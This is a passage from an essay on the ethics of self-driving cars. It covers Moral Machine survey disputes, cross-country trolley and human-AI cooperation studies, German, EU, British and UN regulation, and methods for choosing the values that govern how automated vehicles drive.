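In a published reply, the Moral Machine's researchers pointed out that "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" could just as accurately be worded as killing them indiscriminately, which fewer people would choose. Bigman and Gray's own rewording had lowered support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. The researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders after judging their dilemmas. Visitors could put a slider in the middle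 to show that a trait should not count. The middle was the most common position for status, gender and fitness, but not for age, number of lives, species or obedience to the law.

Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which probably encouraged people to repeat those choices. But the results were similar among visitors who had moved the slider, so the starting position can't fully explain them. Both methods therefore suggest that people reject discrimination by status, gender and fitness when they can do so openly. Their results differ on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the website's visitors still tended to favour the young.

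The reply also makes it less likely that, as Hölzer suspects, most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred not to count lives. The Moral Machine's researchers, who cite the same supplementary tables, say equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

### Trolley cases in 42 countries

The website also had a section with three traditional trolley cases, which did not involve self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. On average across countries, 81 per cent of participants would divert a trolley from five workers onto one, 72 per cent would divert it onto a loop of track where one worker's body would stop it, and 51 per cent would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In every country, support was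 highest for the first case and lowest for the third.

The share of people who accepted a sacrifice varied more between countries. Chinese and Japanese participants were much less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person to save five. However, the United States is among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones, so comparing only these three countries exaggerates the gap between East and West.

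Awad and colleagues found that willingness to sacrifice was higher in countries with high "relational mobility", meaning that people can easily find new friends and partners (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67). Earlier research found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others. Losing a friend's trust is more serious where friends are hard to replace, so people there may be more reluctant to express the view, or even to hold it. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern came mostly from a small number of Asian countries.

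Fifty-one per cent of the sample would push the man, far more than the roughly 10 per cent in the study that Hölzer cites. About a third of the sample were young, college-educated men, and recent research has found growing acceptance of such sacrifices among people born after 1990. If samples can differ by 40 percentage points for reasons like these, a gap of a few points between two countries' web users is weak evidence of a difference between the countries.

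Research with other groups gives some support to the general pattern. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) cites a survey of 45 countries with broadly similar results. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) found that members of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, who live very differently from most of the website's visitors, also readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several. But participants in these studies judged what a person should do on the spot. People may hold a company to a different standard when it programs the same choice into thousands of cars.

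### Customs of yielding and merging

The large surveys leave out everyday driving, where local habits matter most. In Pittsburgh, drivers going straight have priority by law, but when the light turns green they often let the first oncoming car turn left. People call this the Pittsburgh left. A self-driving car that sets off promptly there may meet a driver who expects to turn first. But if the car waits for an oncoming driver to turn left in a city without the custom, it holds up everyone behind it for no reason.

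Customs for merging and signalling vary too. Where a lane ends in heavy traffic, German law has drivers stay in it to the end and then take turns merging, like the teeth of a zip. Many American drivers move over early and think anyone who drives past the queue is pushing in, even though some state transport departments recommend the zip method. In Britain, a driver who flashes the headlights often means "go ahead", although the Highway Code advises using the signal only to make others aware of the vehicle. In some other countries, it more often means "I'm not stopping".

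A company could therefore give courtesy the same weight in all its cars and still need them to drive differently from city to city, because the courtesy formula depends on how other drivers will respond, which varies with local custom. Designers need local data to predict those responses, but they don't have to copy every local habit. If drivers in a city rarely stop for people waiting at crosswalks, the software should predict that other cars probably won't stop, but its own car should still do so.

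### Taking advantage of a machine

People may also treat machines differently from how they treat one another. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) use the example of two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they can pass each other. A driver who expects the other to slow down can save time by pushing through, but if both push through, both have to stop.

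Karpus and colleagues studied this kind of conflict with two games played once for small sums of money. They recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each participant played with either a person or an AI agent, and knew which. The researchers had the AI cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each of them 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the other game, a prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. The percentages who cooperated were:

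| Game and country | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Americans expected the AI in the first player's role to cooperate about as often as a person would, but they exploited the AI much more often and felt less guilty about it. On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, participants who had exploited a cooperative AI averaged 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan.

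These differences would affect the choice of a machine playing first. Trusting the other player earns it 70 points with probability p and nothing otherwise, so trust earns more on average than the safe 30 points when p is above about 43 per cent. At the rates in the table, trust would earn the machine an average of 39 points with a Japanese partner and 24 with an American one. A machine designed only to maximise its own score would cooperate in Japan and refuse to in the United States, so the same software could look considerate in one country and guarded in the other.

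Karpus and colleagues conclude that this readiness to exploit machines is absent in Japan, which goes a little further than their data. The Japanese second players cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with people. That difference was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The data better support the claim that Japanese players exploited the AI less than Americans did, though this difference was clear in the Trust game and uncertain in the prisoner's dilemma.

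The reasons for the difference are also uncertain. Karpus and colleagues cite a review in which people in Japan viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did, which counts against the common explanation that Japanese religious traditions allow objects to have souls. In the games, the AI earned points for itself, whereas a robotaxi carries passengers, and drivers who remember this may feel worse about pushing in front of it. Drivers in New York often took priority from a yielding car, but drivers in Osaka may behave differently, so the results are a reason to test such a car separately in each country.

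### Germany's ethics code and its law

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. They included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop, several professors and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. It concluded that the state should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It also concluded that designers should prevent dilemmas, for example by making cars drive defensively around vulnerable road users.

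For unavoidable crashes, the commission banned any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also banned offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These two statements are compatible if the programming lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be in danger. They are harder to reconcile when a car already has five people in front of it and one to the side. The commission thought nobody could standardise a real choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that was beyond ethical dispute.

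The commission ruled that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A passenger has chosen to make a trip, so the car should not save that passenger by driving onto a pavement and killing a pedestrian. The rule is less helpful in Millar's tunnel case, where a child has run into the road. If being in the road makes someone involved, then both the child and the passenger are involved, and the rule doesn't favour either.

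Writing a year later, Awad and colleagues reported that most people in their survey shared the commission's view that human life comes before animal life. But the code's ban on distinguishing by age conflicted with the preference for saving the young, and the researchers warned governments to expect a backlash when a car sacrificed children. That may happen, but a backlash would be just as likely after a crash in which the car had no choice, because the public would react to the child's death rather than to how the car made its decision.

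Germany made some of these ideas binding in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. A car's accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm and must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The act doesn't rank occupants against people outside the car, and it leaves out the commission's sentence about uninvolved people.

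The act is also stricter about traffic rules than California's safety exception. A car that could continue only by breaking the law must put itself in a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. It then suggests possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who can approve one remotely. A German robotaxi stuck behind a broken-down van can therefore get past, but a person has to take responsibility for the decision. This protects people from bad judgements by the software, though drivers behind may have to wait for the supervisor's answer.

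### European and British standards

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Moral Machine researcher Jean-François Bonnefon, moved the discussion from single crashes to the distribution of risk. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) recommended that cars adapt to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, rather than the reverse. It suggested that a car might have to behave differently around these groups to give them the same protection as everyone else.

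It would be hard to protect cyclists and car occupants equally. Suppose a collision does an average harm of 0.4 to a cyclist and 0.04 to a car's occupant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two then face the same risk only if the cyclist is one-tenth as likely to be in a collision. Slower driving would make collisions rarer and less harmful, but it would also lengthen trips.

Bonnefon and colleagues thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. In their view, its behaviour could count as ethical if it resulted from continuously distributing risk in a way that improved safety and reduced inequality between categories of road users. This resembles the Munich planner's approach and faces the same levelling-down objection, although requiring safety to improve rules out some of the worst cases.

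The European Commission (2022) then laid down approval rules for fully automated vehicles that are unusually direct about occupants. The car must not give the people inside it priority over those outside, and it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer that programmed its car to put occupants first, as Mercedes-Benz once appeared to promise, would break the first requirement. However, that requirement, like a rule to minimise deaths, does not settle the tunnel problem.

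Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the cars.

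Hölzer warns of a shift of risk onto people outside cars, which an overall improvement in road safety could hide. Judging self-driving cars against a careful driver gives some protection against this, since a careful driver leaves cyclists plenty of room. The act doesn't specify how to divide risk between occupants and others, and its safety test doesn't mention personal traits. The act therefore leaves both subjects to the minister's principles and to other British law, including discrimination law.

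The German, European and British rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Status | Occupants and people outside | Personal traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code, 2017 | Advice | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Must not count in unavoidable crashes |
| European expert report, 2020 | Advice | Extra care for vulnerable road users, to make protection more equal | Cars and services should not discriminate |
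| German act, 2021 | Law | Human life first, with no ranking between the two groups | Must not count when lives conflict |
| EU approval rules, 2022 | Law | People outside must not rank below occupants | Must not count when lives conflict |
| British act, 2024 | Law | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | No specific rule in the safety test |

### China and the United Nations

In July 2025, an AI ethics committee connected with China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for the development of driving automation. The guidelines give researchers and companies general principles, such as putting human safety first and treating people fairly. Almost every government would endorse these principles, but a company can't work out from them alone how much risk a passenger should accept to protect a cyclist, or whether sparing a child first would be fair.

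In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries voted on the rules twice, under two treaties with different effects. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimous. A car approved in one of these countries can go on sale in the others without further checks.

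The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals. Canada, for example, still has to write its own rules, according to Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027. The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

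Manufacturers must show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main duties in the version for the 1998 agreement. A manufacturer needs a system for managing safety and a way to monitor its cars after they go on sale, and it must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describing the draft, contrasts this approach with setting a single performance figure that every car must reach.

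A safety case suits a technology that varies widely between companies, and it requires manufacturers to explain their reasoning. But "no unreasonable risk" limits how much risk a car may create without determining who should bear it. Two manufacturers could both argue convincingly that their cars are safe, even if one car passed cyclists closely and the other kept its passengers waiting. It also leaves open whether a car may take personal traits into account.

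According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a working group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 includes how to assess whether a car drives like a "competent and careful" driver, and how it interacts with other road users. Local custom makes both harder to standardise. Japan and Germany both belong to the 1958 agreement, so a car approved in one can be sold in the other, but a competent and careful driver from Munich would still have to learn local driving customs in Osaka.

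### Where the rules agree

All these rules put preventing crashes ahead of deciding who should die in them. The German and British standards compare the cars with human drivers, and the UN regulation makes companies keep checking their cars' safety after approval. None of the rules lets an owner buy a car that treats strangers' lives as worth less, though only the EU's approval rules explicitly exclude this.

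German and EU law also both ignore personal traits when lives conflict. The Moral Machine's clusters differed most over those traits, so lawmakers have set aside much of the disagreement the survey found. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people would accept this, at least in the United States and Britain. Ignoring these traits also means that cars don't have to rely on sensors to guess a stranger's age or status in the last second before a crash.

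The ban doesn't prevent a car from taking extra care around children. Children are more likely than adults to run into the road, so a car can slow down near them without valuing their lives above anyone else's. The German commission wanted cars to drive defensively and anticipate danger, which they can do outside a school every day. Parents who want cars to protect their children would gain far more from this than from a rule about whom to hit when the brakes fail.

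## Why there is no consensus, and who should decide

Even governments that agree self-driving cars should prevent crashes and ignore people's personal traits have not settled how long a car's passengers should wait behind a cyclist. People may disagree because they expect different results from waiting, because they value the cyclist's safety differently, or because they object to a car company making the decision. Better evidence would resolve only some of these disputes.

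### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about facts. The Law Commission of England and Wales asked in a consultation whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit, and Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reviewed the replies in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. The consultation's 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces and private individuals. Some said never, because a faster car hits harder and any tolerance would become the new limit. Others thought a car keeping to the limit in faster traffic would provoke other drivers into dangerous overtaking, or that a car might need extra speed to finish overtaking before it met an oncoming vehicle. Both sides want fewer injuries, and researchers could test their predictions.

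People who accept the same facts can still weigh shared values differently. In the first worked example, overtaking a cyclist saved eight seconds and added two units of risk, so the car waited only if its weight on risk was above 4. Someone who would set the weight at 3 wants the car to overtake, while someone who would set it at 6 wants it to wait. Both care about the cyclist and about the passengers' time, and a more accurate risk model would not make them agree on the weight.

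A third kind of dispute is over which values count at all. Suppose a pedestrian crosses against a red signal. Some people think this weakens the pedestrian's claim to protection, as the responsibility cost in the Munich planner implies. Others want fault left out of the formula altogether, not just given a small weight.

People can also agree on what a car should do but disagree about who has the authority to require it. A San Francisco resident might be happy with how Waymo's cars treat cyclists but object that the state licenses the cars and the city has little say. Conversely, drivers who think a speed limit is too low often obey it because they accept the council's right to set it.

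Real disputes often mix these kinds. The Law Commission also asked whether a car should ever mount the pavement. Most respondents would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third to keep traffic moving. Support fell as the reason became less urgent, which suggests respondents largely shared an order of priorities. Those who would never allow it worried that children or disabled people might be unable to get out of the way, which is partly a question of fact.

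### The argument from disagreement

One response to all this is that no way of driving can be right everywhere. The argument runs as follows:

1. Societies give different answers about how a car should balance people's interests.
2. No neutral method can rank these answers, because every method relies on values that some society rejects.
3. If no neutral method can rank the answers, none of them is better than the others.
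4. So no single implemented ethics is right for all societies.

The first premise is true but easy to overstate. Survey answers change when people can ask for equal treatment, and some differences in driving come from applying the same value to different local customs. For example, a car that expects the Pittsburgh left in Pittsburgh but not in Boston may be equally considerate in both cities.

The second premise is too strong, because some comparisons need hardly any shared values. Suppose three settings would have these results over the same number of trips:

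| Setting | Cyclists injured | Occupants injured | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 20 minutes |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 20 minutes |
| Z | 6 | 5 | 21 minutes |

Anyone who cares about cyclists at all should prefer Y to X, whatever they think a minute is worth. The choice between Y and Z depends on how much a minute is worth, and reasonable people may differ about that. A society could therefore be wrong to choose X even if there is no single right choice between Y and Z.

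The third premise is the weakest. Doctors once disagreed about whether germs cause disease and had no agreed way to settle it, but one side was right. A survey can show that people disagree about a moral question, but it cannot show that the question has no correct answer. Unanimity would not prove an answer correct either, since everybody could be mistaken.

A defender of the argument can reply that microscopes and experiments settled the dispute about germs, while moral disputes often persist among people who have all the relevant facts. That is a good reason to doubt that every conflict on the road has exactly one right answer. But it gives us little reason to think that all answers are equally good, because hardly anybody would defend a car that ran over a pedestrian to save its passengers two seconds.

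It is also unclear what counts as a society. If a setting is right for a country simply because most people there accept it, cyclists who campaign for more room are wrong until most people agree with them. Human rights give them some protection before then. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life and forbids discrimination on grounds including sex, property and social origin. A government that made cars favour high-status pedestrians would struggle to reconcile that policy with the covenant, however popular it was. But the covenant would not help the government choose between Y and Z.

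A weaker version of the conclusion holds without the third premise. Several ways of balancing time against risk may be acceptable, just as driving on either side of the road is acceptable as long as each country picks one. A town full of cyclists may have good reasons to choose differently from a town with few. This gives societies some freedom to differ, but it doesn't entitle a company to choose the most profitable setting.

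### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues want governments to make these choices explicitly. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad a car's possible actions are, based on an approximation of a society's values. It resembles a cost function whose weights are public. To decide whether to briefly exceed the speed limit or mount a kerb, the car would estimate the results of each option and take the one with the highest score. They want the function to govern all driving, because nobody could define in advance which situations are exceptional enough to need it.

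An international body, such as the United Nations' road safety forum, would design the framework. Each country's transport ministry would then set the values, under a minister accountable to voters. Manufacturers could still make their cars sporty or comfortable within those limits, but owners could not change the function, which rules out the ethical knob.

Reed and colleagues argue that people have to write the function because a system trained on examples cannot work out the values behind them or justify its decisions. This is a good argument for stating priorities openly, but a published function would not guarantee good driving. Uber's car in Tempe failed mainly because it mispredicted the woman's path, and even an excellent function would have given a bad answer with the same predictions. Reed and colleagues also recommend making safety the primary goal, but this leaves open whose safety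 comes first when interests conflict.

A less ambitious scheme would set only a minimum standard internationally. Suppose every country adopted the limit of 2 units of risk from the first worked example, so that cars everywhere waited behind that cyclist. If overtaking carried only 1.8 units and waiting carried none, the limit would allow overtaking, and the decision would depend on each country's weight on risk. Saving eight seconds would justify overtaking only at weights below about 4.4, so a country with a weight of 3 would let the car pass and a country with a weight of 6 would make it wait. The UN regulation's ban on "unreasonable risk" is also a minimum standard, but it sets no numerical limit.

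### Asking the British public

To find out whether a community could supply the values for such a function, the consultancy Reed Mobility led a study of a hypothetical self-driving bus. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey and held two workshops in London with 15 people in total. The bus would carry up to 12 passengers at no more than 25 miles an hour. Survey respondents rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree):

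| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| After a crash, government investigators must receive the bus's data | 8.9 |
| The bus should not break traffic rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.7 |
| The bus should break traffic rules to avoid a collision | 7.3 |
| The bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at some risk to its passengers | 7.0 |
| In an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, the bus should put its passengers first | 5.2 |
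| The bus may take more risks to make up lost time | 3.4 |

Respondents agreed most about sharing data after a crash. Evans and colleagues would class this as structural ethics, which covers matters such as accountability and privacy. Respondents agreed less about what Evans and colleagues call tactical ethics, or how a machine should act when people's claims compete. On putting passengers first, a quarter chose the midpoint, about 14 per cent gave one of the two lowest scores, and a similar share gave one of the two highest.

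Workshop participants disagreed about which values count. Some wanted the bus to brake hard for a dog even if passengers were hurt, while others put the passengers first. When the organisers added a moped following the bus too closely, one participant would rather have endangered its rider than the dog, because the rider was breaking the rules. Another thought the bus must protect everyone, "even stupid people who are crossing the road".

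Reed and colleagues were puzzled that survey respondents would break traffic rules to prevent a collision, while workshop participants called obeying them essential. Much of this conflict may come from the questions, because the survey described a pedestrian in the road, while the main workshop discussion of rules concerned a bus trying to make up time. Someone could consistently want the bus to cross a white line to save a life but not to make up time. The two groups did disagree about ambulances. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let one through, but most participants in the second workshop did not.

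The researchers identified five "red lines" with broad support. Self-driving vehicles should improve safety, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, protect all road users equally, and share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, subject to privacy law. The red line against taking risks to save time or money cannot be taken literally, because any moving bus takes some risk to get people somewhere sooner. One participant recalled a bus that had edged out of a blocked junction and said they would otherwise still be on it.

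Reed and colleagues conclude that, on many topics, people cannot agree on a mathematical description of good driving. But they suspect that some participants disagreed only because they pictured the scenes differently, so they suggest showing people simulations and adjusting details such as the gap in traffic. If two people watch the same bus pull into the same gap and still disagree, they probably differ over values.

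The survey recruited mainly through Facebook, and 15 Londoners are not a representative sample of Britain. The answers may also not apply to cars, because hard braking is more dangerous for people standing on a bus than for people wearing seat belts.

### Learning a rule from votes

Another approach is to collect people's judgements about particular cases and let software find the weights. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Their method has four steps:

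1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes, each described by features such as the number of victims and their ages.
2. Software estimates how much weight each voter gives to each feature.
3. It averages the voters' weights to make a single model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with that model and takes the best.

The car would use the model only when it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine what to do. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with their type of model, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first under almost any common voting rule, so the choice of rule hardly matters. Designers' earlier decisions about whom to ask and which features to include matter more. In Germany, for example, designers would have to leave out age and gender.

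One justification for such a system is that votes are evidence of a right answer. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for ways to combine opinions so that the result comes as close as possible to an approximate "ground-truth" ethical principle. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a case correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if most people share a bias, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that the Moral Machine data presumably reflect each region's cultural values, whereas designers of a moral machine would want to know whether the machine is moral.

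The other justification is that people should have a democratic say in how cars treat them, whether or not their answers are correct. On this view, the method has to be fair to those it outvotes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, tested this with a simple model of a majority and a minority. They represent each group's weights as an arrow. The groups have identical priorities when the arrows are 0 degrees apart and disagree about everything when they are 180 degrees apart. Averaging produces a third arrow between the two, and the closer it is to the minority's arrow, the more disputes the minority wins.

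For a minority of 30 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its 30 per cent, and it does worst when it disagrees most. Strategic voting makes this worse. When the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, the majority can exaggerate by reporting an arrow about 25 degrees further from the minority's. The average then points exactly where the majority wanted, so the minority gets nothing. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group could do better by changing its report.

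The model assumes that everyone within a group has the same views, which is never true of real voters. Visitors to a website had little reason to vote strategically, but cycling campaigns and taxi companies would have good reason to if the result controlled real cars. Using the middle answer for each weight instead of the average would be no better, because in this model the majority would then win every time, even if everyone were honest. Choosing one voter at random and using that person's weights would give the minority a 30 per cent chance of getting its way and remove any reason to lie, but few people would want a stranger's opinions to determine how an entire fleet drives.

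### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. This test compares one person's objection with another's and does not add up small objections from many people. If a close pass would put a cyclist in serious danger, the cyclist's objection outweighs those of 300 queued drivers who would each lose eight seconds, because none of them has as strong a complaint.

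This approach gives individuals far more protection than averaging does, but it is hard to apply to small risks. If a cyclist's objection to being passed is judged by the worst possible outcome, saving time could never justify passing, or much driving at all. If the objection weakens as a crash becomes less likely, a careful pass is acceptable, but designers again need to know how small the probability must be. People who disagree about that will probably also disagree about which objections are reasonable.

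### Politics instead of morality

Himmelreich thought self-driving cars called for a political compromise. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, go further and argue that the main questions about regulating them are political rather than moral. In their terms, a moral question is about what someone should do about other people's interests, while a political question is about how a community can best pursue its own ends with the means it has. Those ends might include security, freedom and welfare, and each community ranks them for itself.

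On this view, lawmakers should treat people's moral opinions as facts to take into account, but shouldn't expect a survey to reveal the right answer, since majority approval doesn't make something good. Asking moral philosophers doesn't solve the problem either, because they disagree too, and somebody still has to decide which of them to follow.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues deny that this makes all policies equally good. A community that puts safety first but lets cars speed past schools has failed by its own standard. But they leave it to empirical research to determine how a community ranks its goals, so the dispute between settings Y and Z returns at that stage.

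The political view also needs more protection for minorities. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say that a law giving priority to pedestrians' safety would not favour one part of society, because anyone can walk one day and travel by car the next. But some people walk more than others, and a community that ranked mobility above safety would put most of the extra risk on those who cannot afford a car. They could fairly ask whether the law treats them justly, which is a moral question, and Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that anyone may judge a law morally. Their view is therefore more convincing as an account of how people who disagree can settle on one rule than as a reason to stop asking whether the rule is right.

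### Minorities, borders and later change

The approaches differ in what happens to people who lose the argument, to cars that cross a border, and to rules that go out of date:

| Approach | Minorities | Crossing a border | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| International minimum with local settings | The minimum protects them, but local majorities can outvote them above it | The minimum stays the same and local settings change | Slow for the minimum, quicker for local settings |
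| Ethical goal functions | Governments consult them but guarantee them no share of decisions | The car switches to the next country's values | Officials revise the values as evidence comes in |
| Learning from votes | Averaging gives them less than their share | Depends on whose votes the model includes | Needs new votes and a new model |
| Principles nobody could reasonably reject | Each person's strongest objection counts | The principles stay the same but local conditions may differ | New facts or objections can overturn a principle |
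| Politics instead of morality | Depends on the community's ends and laws | All cars follow the rules of the territory they are in | The legislature amends the law |

A software update can switch a car to another country's values at the border, but a cyclist who crosses the same border has to learn how close the cars there will pass. International minimum standards would limit the surprise. Changes over time cause a similar problem, because a pedestrian used to last year's cars may misjudge this year's. Governments should therefore announce major changes to a car's priorities as they would a new speed limit.

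A combination of these approaches looks better than any one of them. An international minimum standard, backed by human rights, could protect people who are always outvoted and people who cannot vote, such as children and foreign visitors. Above that minimum, elected legislatures have the best claim to decide how much a car should delay its passengers to make cyclists safer, because they can consult the people affected and voters can remove them. A company profits from the time its cars save, so it should not make that decision alone.

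Legislators could specify behaviour that anyone can measure, such as how much room a car must leave a cyclist and how long it should wait for a safe place to pass. They are unlikely to debate the exponent in a cost function, and a neural network may contain no single weight for them to set.
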